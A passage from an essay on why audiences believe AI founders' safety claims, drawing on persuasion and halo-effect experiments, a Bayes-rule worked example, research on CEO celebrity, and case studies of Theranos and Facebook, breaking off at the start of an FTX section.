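The sources in the Yale experiment could plausibly have argued either side, but a founder talking about their own product has an interest in one. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how such an interest affects persuasion, using a newspaper interview with a career criminal. When he argued for weaker courts, he persuaded hardly anyone. When he argued for stronger courts, which would have been bad for him, he was about as persuasive as a respected official making the same case. The second version became a stock example in teaching, as in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. Psychologists call this *arguing against interest*, or saying something that appears to hurt the speaker, and audiences tend to find it more credible.

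In a 1978 paper, *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed that listeners ask themselves why a speaker took a position. The reason may be the evidence, or it may be one of two biases. With knowledge bias, the speaker is sincerely wrong. With reporting bias, the speaker knows better but doesn't say so.

To separate the two suspicions, they had students read a politician's speech on a conflict between environmental protection and industry. Some students learned of past commitments that would incline the politician to one side. Others learned that the audience strongly favoured one side. Students who then read the position they expected attributed it to the politician's background or audience and discounted the speech. Those who read the opposite position thought the politician less biased and changed their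 opinions more. Students also doubted the sincerity of a politician who had told a partisan audience what it wanted to hear.

Suspicions of reporting bias and knowledge bias in an AI founder call for different evidence. Someone who suspects reporting bias might be reassured if the founder gave away their shares. That would not reassure someone who suspects knowledge bias, and who thinks that ten years among like-minded colleagues have left the founder unable to see the risks, or unable to see anything but the risks. Edison's refusal to sell alternating current addressed only the suspicion of reporting bias.

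Listeners can also correct for bias without ignoring the speaker. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value hypothetical used cars using price-guide figures and estimates from people who had examined the cars. The examiners varied in mechanical expertise and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. Estimates from more expert examiners influenced the valuations more. Bias called for a different adjustment. A buyer who expects the seller's friend to estimate high can lower the figure and still use it, so a middling estimate from that friend is bad news about the car. Similarly, an attentive listener may learn more from a founder's lukewarm assurance than from a glowing one.

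Listeners who reason like this should discount an assurance more heavily than a warning. Any company would like people to think its product is safe, so it has an obvious reason to say so whatever the evidence. A founder's warning that the product could be catastrophic resembles the criminal's plea for stronger courts, but it only counts as arguing against interest if the audience believes it harms the founder. People who think that alarm makes a product sound powerful, or brings in rules that burden smaller competitors, will take the warning for a sales pitch. People have disputed since 2023 whether AI founders' warnings are sales pitches. The press can also influence how audiences judge a warning by presenting it as a sacrifice.

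### The halo effect

People may also believe a founder's claims about safety because they admire the founder for other achievements. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, and for decades most of the evidence for it was that people who rate someone highly on one trait tend to rate them highly on others. This is weak evidence, since the traits might really go together.

In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson varied how likable the same person was. They filmed two interviews with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed discussion with his students, and in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one interview. On an eight-point scale of liking, they rated the warm version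 5.48 on average and the cold version 3.18.

The students also rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, and the great majority of the cold group disliked it. To check that he hadn't smiled more in one film, Nisbett and Wilson played the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in both.

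Hardly any of the students realised what had happened. Most said that their liking for the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Those who had watched the cold interview thought that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him, rather than the reverse. A pollster therefore can't just ask people whether admiring Elon Musk's rockets affects their opinion of Grok's safety, because they may sincerely deny it and be wrong.

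In the Michigan experiment, warmth influenced judgments about matters of taste. Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1974 experiment in which male students gave an essay a higher mark if they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. That task is a little closer to judging a company's work. Neither result shows that admiring a founder's technical achievements makes people think the founder is honest or thorough about testing.

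The participants in these early experiments were mostly students, often from a single university, who read or watched material the researchers chose. Most of the topics, such as courts, cinemas and a teacher's accent, required no technical knowledge. The atomic submarine was the main exception, and the results for it come from 61 readings. None of the speakers was telling people whether to worry about a possibly dangerous product that the speaker had made. The experiments give good reason to think that a speaker's image affects belief, but almost no basis for estimating how large the effect would be for an AI founder. Researchers have only recently begun to test messages about AI on wider samples.

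### How far a founder's word should move a listener

Probability theory offers a way to work out how much a statement ought to change someone's mind. The listener needs three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand (*b*), how often this speaker would make it if it were true (*t*), and how often the speaker would make it if it were false (*f*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

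belief afterwards = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a listener thinks an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and its founder says it is safe. If the founder would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the listener's belief that the system is safe should rise from 0.5 to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.400), or 0.54. The increase is small because the founder would probably have said the system was safe anyway. If the founder would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the listener's belief should rise to 0.82.

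Warnings work the same way, though listeners usually start with a lower probability. The table adds a listener who puts the chance of serious danger at 0.1 and hears from a founder who would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| The founder says | Belief before | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
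| "It is safe" | 0.50 | 95% | 80% | 0.54 |
| "It is safe" | 0.50 | 90% | 20% | 0.82 |
| "It is dangerous" | 0.10 | 90% | 60% | 0.14 |
| "It is dangerous" | 0.10 | 90% | 10% | 0.50 |

Persuasive founders differ from unpersuasive ones mostly in the fourth column, which shows how often they would make the claim if it were false. Both suspicions that Eagly and her colleagues distinguished raise that figure. Founders with a reporting bias call unsafe systems safe because they benefit from it, and founders with a knowledge bias do so because they can't tell the systems are unsafe. When founders argue against their own interest, the figure falls, since people seldom raise false alarms that hurt them. If raising alarm is profitable, false alarms become more common and a warning is weaker evidence.

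Hero framing would affect this calculation by lowering the listener's estimate of how often the founder would make the claim if it were false. Presenting the founder as selfless makes a convenient falsehood seem less likely, and presenting the founder as a genius makes an honest mistake seem less likely. If a profile persuades the first listener that the founder would call an unsafe system safe 50% of the time instead of 80%, the same assurance raises belief in the system's safety to 0.66 instead of 0.54. If a profile lowers the expected rate of false alarms in the third row from 60% to 30%, belief in the danger rises to 0.25 instead of 0.14.

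These are the listener's estimates, and they can be badly wrong. Suppose the founder's real figures are those in the first row of the table, but a flattering profile has convinced the listener of those in the second. The listener will then be 82% confident in a claim that is only 54% likely to be true, given the founder's word. A hostile profile can cause the opposite mistake, leading people to dismiss a warning from someone who rarely raises false alarms.

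The formula also applies when a founder says nothing. If a founder had a 95% chance of announcing that a safe system was safe and an 80% chance of saying the same about an unsafe one, silence should lower the listener's belief that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.2, a much larger change than the announcement would cause. None of these experiments tested silence, and real listeners may well not notice it, particularly because a founder who declines to give an assurance rarely makes the news.

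## How the business press makes heroes of founders: research from 1985 on

Most people never meet the founders whose safety claims they hear, so they rely largely on news coverage to judge how often a founder would be wrong or dishonest. Since the 1980s, management scholars have studied how that coverage comes to attribute a company's results to one person. They have mostly looked at chief executives of large American companies, only some of whom founded the firm, and have rarely asked about safety. Even so, their work is the best available account of how coverage shapes a founder's image.

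### The romance of leadership

In 1985 James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich proposed that people overrate leaders' effect on company performance and underrate the effects of employees, the state of the industry and outside events. They called this the *romance of leadership*. Outsiders can't see many of the causes of a company's results, and attributing those results to a brilliant or foolish leader gives them a simple explanation that also seems to predict next year's results.

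According to a later paper by Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, also called *The Romance of Leadership*, Meindl and his colleagues drew their evidence from the press, academic journals, students' interest in leadership and three experiments. They thought the habit of attributing a company's results to its leaders was strongest when the company did extremely well or extremely badly. They also thought that journalists encouraged the habit, and that leaders did too by exaggerating how much they controlled. Founders of successful technology companies fit this pattern, since their firms have grown extremely fast and they can now address millions of people without a journalist.

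*Over-attribution* means giving leaders more credit or blame than their part in events warrants, and it is hard to demonstrate. Researchers can show that people cite leaders more often when results are extreme. To show that people are mistaken, they would also need to know how much the leaders contributed, and scholars still disagree about that.

### From a news story to a celebrity

In *Believing One's Own Press*, Hayward, Rindova and Pollock (2004) explain how ordinary reporting makes business leaders famous. Reporters have to explain by a deadline why a company is doing well, often without knowing the industry well. Weighing interest rates, suppliers, patents and the work of several thousand employees would take months, so they look for a person whose behaviour could account for the result.

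Journalists can more easily make heroes of chief executives whose actions are distinctive (rivals aren't doing the same) and consistent (they act that way year after year). Suppose demand for a product doubles and every company selling it prospers. Crediting one firm's success to a chief executive who did what everyone else did would be unconvincing, but crediting it to one who has refused for years to advertise seems plausible, even if demand was the main cause. Personal quirks make the story more vivid. Other journalists then repeat the explanation, and the chief executive becomes a celebrity.

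In the last step, executives who believe their coverage become overconfident about what they have achieved and what they can do next, and they persist with whatever made them famous. Hayward and his colleagues proposed this as a theory and didn't test it. If they are right, founders who overrate their own judgment because of heroic coverage are more likely to be sincerely wrong about safety, which is knowledge bias, and people who read the same coverage are less likely to suspect it.

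In *The Push and Pull of Attaining CEO Celebrity*, Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues found that some chief executives become celebrities because the press seeks them out and others because they promote themselves. Reporters were drawn to executives who were women or not white, and to those whose companies departed from industry practice. Executives promoted themselves in press releases and on social media, but this seldom led to the highest level of celebrity without an unusual personal story. Celebrity had little or no relation to company performance.

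D'Oria, Pfarrer and colleagues (2025), in *It's All About Me (Or Is It Us?)*, argue that a firm can also steer fame towards its leader or towards itself through its choice of main character, plot and narrator for its announcements. Warren Buffett is more famous than Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company he led, while Pinterest is more famous than its co-founder Ben Silbermann. Apple and Steve Jobs shared the attention. On this theory, Dario Amodei's essay of November 2026, which starts with the Amodei family, would do more to build a personal following than OpenAI's statement of the same day, which had the company among its three bylines. D'Oria and her colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on audiences.

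### Measuring the tone of founder coverage

In *Entrepreneurship Bias and the Mass Media*, Suárez, White and colleagues (2021) measured how much more warmly newspapers write about founders than about hired managers. They collected more than 800,000 excerpts from the New York Times and the Financial Times that contained the words "entrepreneur", "founder", "executive" or "manager".

The collection was too large for people to read, so the researchers trained a program to classify it. In a business school laboratory, 190 people rated their emotional reactions to 8,996 excerpts from the 2013 New York Times on a five-point scale, with at least three people rating each excerpt. The program counted the words in each excerpt, learned which words went with good and bad reactions, and then sorted the whole collection into positive and negative.

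| Newspaper and years | Words in the excerpt | Excerpts | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 1999–2014 | entrepreneur or founder | 88,253 | 81% |
| New York Times, 1999–2014 | executive or manager | 406,757 | 53% |
| Financial Times, 2003–2014 | entrepreneur or founder | 35,331 | 74% |
| Financial Times, 2003–2014 | executive or manager | 282,724 | 54% |

Managers appeared between four and eight times as often as founders, but coverage of founders was much friendlier. This gap in tone lasted throughout the period in both newspapers. Founder-led companies such as Facebook and Amazon had a similar but slightly smaller advantage over older, established firms.

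The founders' advantage over managers changed significantly when the financial crisis began in September 2008, and again when the government bailed out the carmakers two months later. Suárez and colleagues suspect that people became disillusioned with big established firms. The collapse of Enron, the energy company that hid its debts, did not significantly change the tone about managers. Simon Parker, one of the researchers, suggested in the university's 2020 announcement of the findings that people enjoy stories in which the "little guy" beats greedy corporations. Some founders have since become heads of the world's largest corporations, and may have kept some of the goodwill people feel towards underdogs.

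These percentages are a rough measure of tone and a poor measure of hero framing. The program matched the human raters on only 72% of the excerpts used to test it. Because it counts words, it can also learn to treat "entrepreneur" as positive regardless of the rest of the sentence. The raters reported how an excerpt made them feel, not whether it credited the founder with the company's success, so news that a start-up had raised money could count as positive without portraying anyone as a hero.

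Suárez and colleagues found that in the United States, warmer coverage of entrepreneurs tended both to precede and to follow rises in self-employment. In Britain, it only tended to follow them. Journalists may be shaping the public's admiration for founders or sharing it. The data end in 2014, before the scandals at Theranos and FTX, so they can't show whether newspapers have since become more sceptical.

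### Typecasting

Several earlier studies had found that celebrity chief executives were bad for their companies in the long run. Jonathan Bundy told ASU Now, in *CEO fame is not always good news, ASU research finds* (2018), that he, Jeffrey Lovelace, Donald Hambrick and Timothy Pollock wanted to work out why. Their paper, *The Shackles of CEO Celebrity* (2018), argues that executives become famous for playing a recognisable role rather than for their achievements in general, and that the role then limits what they can do.

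They distinguish four roles for celebrity CEOs. A *creator* starts a company and builds it up, as Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg did. A *transformer* sees trouble coming and changes a company that still looks healthy. A *rebel* breaks the industry's rules, and a *savior* rescues a company close to failure. In *Risks and Rewards of CEOs Getting Typecast*, Pollock told Butcher that audiences want to see a celebrity do the same thing over and over, so a creator who starts behaving like a reformer loses their approval. Failure or scandal can also turn the hero into a villain.

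Nobody seems to have applied this research to safety, but it suggests that admirers of a founder whom the press has cast as a rebel would rather see the founder ignore an inspector than invite one in. A founder cast as a creator would also be acting out of character by delaying a product to test it further. Audiences might still accept caution from founders whose public image included it from the start, as it did for those who left OpenAI to set up Anthropic.

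### How celebrity turns into infamy

*Infamy* is high public attention combined with negative feeling. In *Celebrity and Infamy?*, Zavyalova, Pfarrer and Reger (2017) argue that a company can be celebrated and infamous at once, because people compare what they read about it with their own values. A profile of a defiant company delights readers who see themselves as defiant and repels others. The theory is about organisations, but it plausibly also applies to people closely identified with a company, as Elon Musk is with Tesla. Musk's reputation has since divided the public in much this way.

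Zavyalova and colleagues also argue that celebrity is easier to lose than infamy because different emotions underlie them. If so, a founder who loses the public's affection should find it hard to regain, and the public would trust the founder's later warnings or assurances less, even if they were better supported than the earlier ones.

Researchers separate celebrity from reputation, which is a more deliberate judgment about whether a company can be relied on to deliver what people value. Reputation can rest on a record of product safety, among other things, while celebrity rests on excitement. Earlier research found that few companies had a great deal of both. Someone deciding whether to believe a company's safety assurance would do better to look at its reputation, but they are more likely to have heard about its celebrity.

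### Little and Winch on the founders' public personas

In *The New Patriarchs of Digital Capitalism*, the media scholars Little and Winch (2021) focus more on who benefits from the admiration of founders than on why people admire them. They studied Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Peter Thiel of PayPal, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, with a chapter on Sheryl Sandberg, an executive who had worked at Google and Facebook. They analysed the language of 95 books about these people and Silicon Valley, including biographies and business manuals, and closely read particular performances, such as Musk's 2018 interview on Joe Rogan's podcast and a video of Bezos taking the Ice Bucket Challenge.

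In a post on the Oxford Politics Blog, Little and Winch describe a standard route to power for founders. In their account, the founder starts in a garage or small office and builds a public persona from "Boy Genius" myths and the promise of changing the world. Meanwhile the company avoids regulation, buys or copies its competitors and resists trade unions. Little and Winch trace the persona to the American frontier, where a bold man claims apparently empty land. In the digital version, the land is cyberspace and people's personal data. Most of the founders present themselves as liberal and public-spirited, and Little and Winch argue that this image makes the companies' less attractive conduct seem legitimate.

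This suggests that an admiring profile can change which questions people ask as well as how they answer them, a point the theory of celebrity mostly leaves out. Readers who picture a founder as a pioneer on empty land won't naturally wonder who inspects the land or who already lived there. On this account, founders summoned to testify before lawmakers tend to obfuscate, which matters more if the lawmakers already see them as geniuses whose work is beyond ordinary understanding.

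Little and Winch didn't measure audiences, so their book is evidence about the images on offer, not about whether the public accepts them. A book written to criticise powerful men will also tend to pick their most calculating performances. In a review, Koskinen adds that the book sometimes treats founders and their companies as the same thing, and thinks this risks strengthening the myth that Little and Winch want to take apart.

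### Whether a leader's image changes opinions of the company

In a 1987 experiment, Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company, with its sales, profits and share price. Every student saw the same figures, but one paragraph attributed the company's success to its leadership, the quality of its employees, market trends or changes in regulation, depending on the version. Students who read the leadership version thought the company more profitable and less risky than the other students did.

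That result hasn't held up, so it isn't good evidence that hero framing can make the same facts look safer. Hammond and colleagues repeated the experiment with 292 business students and 448 working adults, using a fictitious drug company, and found no reliable advantage for the leadership explanation. When they pooled the two groups, participants felt more positive about the company if its success was credited to leadership (7.38 on an 11-point scale) than if it was credited to regulation (6.88), but crediting employees did almost as well (7.31). People may be less impressed by a company that owes its profits to a change in the rules.

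Two more experiments, with 589 and 594 people, attributed a company's success or failure to a male leader, a female leader or market trends. The choice of explanation accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 6% to 12% in 1987. In the last experiment, participants had to keep the text on screen for at least a minute, and also said whether they would buy from the company, invest in it or work there. The explanation made no real difference to these answers either, but whether the company was succeeding or failing made a very large difference.

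Hammond and colleagues can only guess why the original result disappeared. The 1987 students might have been taking a course on leadership, or people today may be more used to judging companies by numbers. The replications are much larger than the original and deserve more weight, but they tested a situation that differs from a famous founder making a safety claim. Participants had five years of financial results and had never heard of the leader, whereas a person reading about an AI model's safety usually has no comparable figures and has often known the founder's name for years.

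*The Face of the Firm* (Love, Lim and Bednar, 2017) used records from the 1990s to test whether a company's reputation depended on its chief executive's press coverage and awards, after allowing for the company's profits, its share price and press coverage of the company itself. The study followed 372 large American companies in Fortune magazine's annual reputation survey, in which financial analysts, executives and directors score companies in their own industry from 0 to 10.

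Companies whose chief executives had favourable coverage scored higher, and there was weaker evidence that unfavourable coverage lowered the score. Heavy coverage of a chief executive, whatever its tone, was if anything associated with slightly lower scores. An award in Financial World magazine's "CEO of the Year" competition raised the company's score by 0.07 points, about a quarter of the usual gap between neighbouring companies in an industry. A company would have needed a 26% rise in its market value to gain as much.

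Adding information about chief executives let Love and colleagues explain 36.0% of the variation in company scores, up from 32.5%. Only 53 of the 472 chief executives won three or more awards in the seven years, and the researchers concluded that a few stars make a considerable difference while most leaders make very little. To try to rule out that good companies produce admired leaders, they weighted the data so that companies with and without an award winner were alike in other respects, but weighting can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

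Love and colleagues also measured tone imprecisely, with a program that counts positive and negative words from a fixed list. When Suárez's team tried the program on newspaper excerpts, it matched human readers only 36% of the time, or 69% if neutral excerpts were left out. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller, so favourable coverage could have more influence than Love and colleagues found.

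The Fortune survey may also show a halo effect. Respondents rate each company on eight qualities, including financial soundness, product quality and responsibility to the community and the environment. The eight ratings are so closely correlated that researchers treat them as a single score. This may be because well-run companies really are better at everything. But if industry experts hardly distinguish a company's finances from its social responsibility, ordinary readers may well not distinguish a founder's commercial success from the quality of the company's safety testing.

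### What happens after the awards

Malmendier and Tate (2009), in *Superstar CEOs*, compared winners of prominent business awards with similar executives who hadn't won. After the award, the winners' companies did worse than before and worse than the comparison group, which suggests that celebrity is a poor guide to ability. Some decline was likely anyway, because judges tend to choose people at their peak, but the comparison with similar executives makes it harder to explain the whole decline that way.

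The winners also took on more outside work, such as directorships and books, and their companies became more likely to manage their earnings, adjusting the accounts to make profits look as investors expected. The decline was greatest where shareholders had least power over the executive. According to D'Oria and colleagues, other researchers found that award winners received an immediate pay rise of about 10% compared with other chief executives.

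The finding on earnings is the closest this research comes to addressing whether celebrated leaders make reliable claims. Published accounts are a company's statements about itself, and they seem to have become less trustworthy just as the public was being told to admire the person in charge. Auditors and regulators check accounts, but nobody routinely checks an AI company's safety claims in the same way. Still, most of the award winners were not founders, and adjusting profits is different from misleading people about danger.

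### Evidence that founders do matter

Some of the credit the press gives leaders is deserved. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used the hospital stays of Danish chief executives as a natural experiment, since a leader's illness usually has little to do with the business. Profits fell while the chief executive was in hospital, but the hospital stays of other senior managers did not have the same effect. The fall in profits was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on highly skilled staff, and AI laboratories fit that description well.

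Founders may matter more than other chief executives. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that large American companies still run by their founders spent more on research and development than others. Investing in all of them from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the market benchmark by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after allowing for other differences between the companies. Founders often lose the job when their companies struggle, so those who remain are partly selected for success, which probably inflates these figures.

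These findings are compatible with the poor results of award winners. Leaders can make a real difference to their companies even if journalists and judges celebrate the wrong ones, or celebrate the right ones just before success makes them overconfident.

Little and Winch also point out that technology founders often hold shares with extra votes, which let them control a company without owning most of it. Such a founder can delay a product or overrule engineers who want to delay it, so a journalist can accurately name the founder as responsible for that decision. But the evidence for founders' influence concerns profits, investment and share prices. It doesn't show that a founder's personal qualities make a product safer, or that a founder who can stop a release knows whether the tests behind it were any good.

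## Theranos, Facebook and FTX: assurances outsiders could not check, 2010–2023

Theranos, Facebook and FTX were young technology companies with famous founders, and each gave the public an assurance that turned out to be wrong. Theranos said its blood tests were accurate, Facebook said it protected people's personal data, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, said its customers' money was safe. Only the blood tests could physically injure anyone, but customers of all three companies had to trust claims they couldn't check. Court records and surveys show who believed these companies more clearly than any evidence that survives from Edison's day.

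### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and soon left Stanford University to run it. She wanted blood tests to require only a finger prick instead of a needle in the arm. Admiring coverage began years before Theranos first offered tests to the public in late 2013. Discoveries in Health Policy (2014), a blog that logged articles about the company, lists a June 2006 profile called "The Lifesaver", which suggested that Holmes might save hundreds of thousands of lives.

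Elizabeth Holmes became widely known through a Fortune cover story in June 2014. *This CEO is out for blood* (Parloff, 2014) quoted her former professor Channing Robertson, who by then worked for Theranos, as saying he could have been looking into the eyes of Steve Jobs or Bill Gates. Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State and a Theranos director, said "She's like a monk" and that he had seen no sign she cared about financial gain. Together, these tributes made Holmes seem unlikely to be mistaken or to lie. The article also reported that investors valued the company at more than $9 billion and that Holmes had kept over half the shares.

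The board also included another former Secretary of State, George Shultz, as well as former Defense Secretary William Perry and retired Marine general James Mattis. Of the directors Parloff named, only Bill Frist, a former senator and heart surgeon, had medical training. The others lent Holmes prestige from their careers in politics and the military.

Theranos's main assurance was that it could run more than 200 common tests on a few drops of blood. Citing trade secrets, Holmes wouldn't explain how or let Fortune photograph the machines. Parloff reported the main scientific objection, that Theranos had published no validation studies (evidence that a test measures what it should) in peer-reviewed journals. But the critic he quoted was a consultant to Quest Diagnostics, a competitor, so readers had an easy reason to discount him.

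The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required manufacturers to get approval before selling testing machines to laboratories, but chose not to require it for tests that a laboratory developed for its own use. Parloff wrote that Theranos bought no analysers from other companies, which would have meant that none of its tests needed approval. The claim about the analysers was false, and it made the company look both more inventive and less in need of inspection.

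According to MD+DI (2016), a medical-device trade publication, the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed with Theranos in 2013 to invest about $50 million and open testing centres in 40 Arizona shops, although Theranos had never let it inside a laboratory. Theranos put reprints of the Fortune story into its fundraising packets, according to Arkansas Business.

In early 2015 Arizona's lawmakers considered a bill to let people order any laboratory test without a doctor. Parloff reported in *Theranos jump-starts consumer lab testing* (2015) that Theranos wrote the bill with the staff of its sponsor, Heather Carter, and that Holmes testified before both chambers' health committees. The bill passed the house 60–0 and the senate 26–2, and the governor signed it at Theranos's laboratory with Holmes standing behind him.

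Those votes are weak evidence that Holmes's fame persuaded anyone. Carter already wanted such tests because of her family's medical history, and by Theranos's count 27 other states permitted them. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2645* (2015) also concerned who could order a test, not whether Theranos's tests worked. But the bill made it easier for patients to bypass their doctors, who were well placed to notice odd results. One Phoenix doctor had caught such a result the previous summer, when a patient's potassium level came back close to critical and another laboratory found it normal.

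On 23 July 2015 Holmes led Vice President Joe Biden on a tour of the Theranos site in Newark, California, as KTVU's *Vice President Joe Biden visits East Bay bio-technology firm* described. Biden called it "the laboratory of the future" and, according to the Washington Examiner, had been promising to visit since sitting next to Holmes at a conference a year earlier. Former employees later said that Holmes and Sunny Balwani, the company's president, had emptied a room, repainted it and filled it with Theranos devices so that Biden wouldn't see the commercial machines in the real laboratory. Their account comes from a book by the journalist John Carreyrou, quoted by the laboratory news service Dark Daily. A visit like this can seem like an outside check even though the host chooses what the visitor sees.

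#### How it came apart

Twelve weeks after Biden's visit, the Wall Street Journal published *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015). A former senior employee said that at the end of 2014 Theranos was running just 15 of its tests on its own machine, the Edison, named after the inventor. It ran about 60 more on conventional machines after diluting the tiny samples, which laboratory experts said could increase errors. For the remaining 130 or so, it used conventional machines and ordinary blood draws from the arm.

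Carreyrou also reported that Theranos had evaded an existing outside check. Several times a year, accredited organisations send laboratories samples to test and compare the results with those of similar laboratories. In early 2014 Theranos staff ran some of these samples on both the Edison and conventional machines and got different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees said Balwani then told them to stop using the Edison for these samples and report only the conventional results, while Theranos kept using the Edison to test patients for the same things. Theranos replied that preservatives in the samples could distort the results from its technology. Regulators heard the allegation in March 2014, three months before the Fortune cover, when an employee complained to New York State's public health laboratory.

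According to KQED, scientists and health writers had been asking questions about Theranos on blogs and social media for months while magazines presented Holmes as a young visionary. RealClearHealth's *The Secret Culprit in the Theranos Mess* (2016) reports that the company's press team usually agreed to interview requests readily, asking what time and where. But Holmes declined Carreyrou's requests for more than five months.

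In December 2015, Fortune's reporter explained his mistake in *How Theranos Misled Me* (Parloff, 2015). He had asked why some customers still had blood drawn from the arm, and Holmes said it helped the company handle the volume of samples. He couldn't see how, but when he pressed the point he was told that he was getting into trade secrets, and he left the exchange out of his profile. Theranos had also shown him what looked like validation studies for scores of tests, which he lacked the expertise to judge. He concluded that Theranos had misled him intentionally, though he didn't think Holmes had lied, and he blamed himself for not pushing harder. *Letter to the Editor* (Buchanan and Task, 2015), the company's response, maintained that Theranos had been honest with him.

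An unannounced federal inspection of Theranos's Newark laboratory in late 2015 settled much of the argument. In a January 2016 letter, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees clinical laboratories, cited "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health, as Nusca (2016) reported in *Theranos Practices 'Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patient Safety,' Government Says*. The agency uses this phrase for violations that have caused serious harm or death or are likely to, according to the Washington Post's *CMS* (2016).

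Theranos then voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015 and sent out tens of thousands of corrected reports (Huddleston, 2016, *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results*). Walgreens ended the partnership in June 2016, about eight months after Carreyrou's first article, and regulators banned Holmes from running a laboratory in July. No pollster seems to have tracked what patients thought, so partners' departures are the best available measure of how quickly trust fell.

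In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud against investors. It acquitted her of defrauding patients and could not agree on three more investor counts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Theranos Founder Elizabeth Holmes Found Guilty Of Investor Fraud*. A separate jury convicted Balwani of defrauding patients. Holmes was sentenced to 135 months in prison. In *USA v. Holmes*, appeals judge Nguyen (2025) upheld both defendants' convictions and noted that Theranos had only ever run 12 different tests on the Edison.

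### Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 with fellow Harvard students, and *Time* named him Person of the Year in 2010. Admiration for him was never as uniform as it was for Holmes. *The Social Network*, a 2010 film, portrayed him as brilliant and disloyal.

Facebook told its users that they controlled who saw their information. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving them by repeatedly letting others see what they had marked as private. Facebook settled and agreed to have an independent firm assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, which concluded that the privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017.

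Facebook learned that Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had passed data from a personality quiz to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 300,000 people had installed the quiz, but Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data on their users' friends, so Kogan had obtained information on up to 87 million people. Facebook demanded that Kogan and the consultancy delete the data, accepted their written assurances that they had, and didn't tell the people affected.

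On the weekend of 17 March 2018, the New York Times and the Observer in London published the story, with Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, as a main source. Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said nothing publicly for five days, according to PRNEWS's *Just 41% of Americans Trust Facebook to Obey Laws*. The press had long credited the company's success to Zuckerberg alone, and when he testified before committees of the Senate and the House in April, he took personal responsibility for its failure. "I started Facebook, I run it, and I'm responsible for what happens here," he said.

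Several pollsters measured trust in Facebook that year, with different questions:

| Pollster | What respondents were asked | Date | Share who agreed or trusted Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute | Agree or not: "Facebook is committed to protecting the privacy of my personal information" | 2011 | 67% |
| Ponemon Institute | Same statement | 2017 | 79% |
| Ponemon Institute | Same statement | Spring 2018 | 27% |
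| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether they trust Facebook to obey laws protecting personal information | March 2018 | 41% |
| Harris Poll | Whether they trust Facebook with their personal information | November 2018 | 22% |

Only Ponemon asked the same question before and after the reports. *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal* (2018) reports that trust fell 52 percentage points in a year. The drop is too large to be sampling error in a survey of 3,000 people, but its exact cause is uncertain. Business Insider's *Trust in Facebook has spectacularly nosedived after its enormous data breach* dates the survey to the week after Wylie's revelations, while the trade magazine AdNews dates it after Zuckerberg's testimony, which it thought he had survived fairly well. If AdNews is right about the timing, the hearings may have added to the fall or softened it.

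None of these questions asked about Zuckerberg. Larry Ponemon, the institute's chairman, attributed the high earlier scores to how much time people spent on Facebook. He told the Financial Times, in remarks Fox News repeated, that users had put the company on "such a high pedestal". He was describing trust that came from using a product. The loss of trust was fairly specific to Facebook. Mintel, a market research firm, found that overall trust in companies holding personal data stayed stable. In the Harris Poll, 49% of respondents trusted Amazon with their data and 41% trusted Google, according to Fortune (2018).

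Few people left Facebook. The Pew Research Center found in mid-2018 that 42% of American adults who used Facebook had taken a break of several weeks or more during the past year, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. But 69% of adults were using Facebook in early 2019, compared with 68% a year before, and the company reported about 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada in every quarter of 2018. People's friends were on Facebook, and no other service offered the same thing. This complicates the links between coverage and policy, because a large change in belief hardly changed what people did. Regulators did act, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion.

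### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and founded FTX with Gary Wang in 2019. He slept on a beanbag and drove a Toyota Corolla. He promised to give away nearly all his money, in keeping with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Forbes put him on its cover in October 2021, and Fortune asked on its August 2022 cover whether he was the next Warren Buffett.

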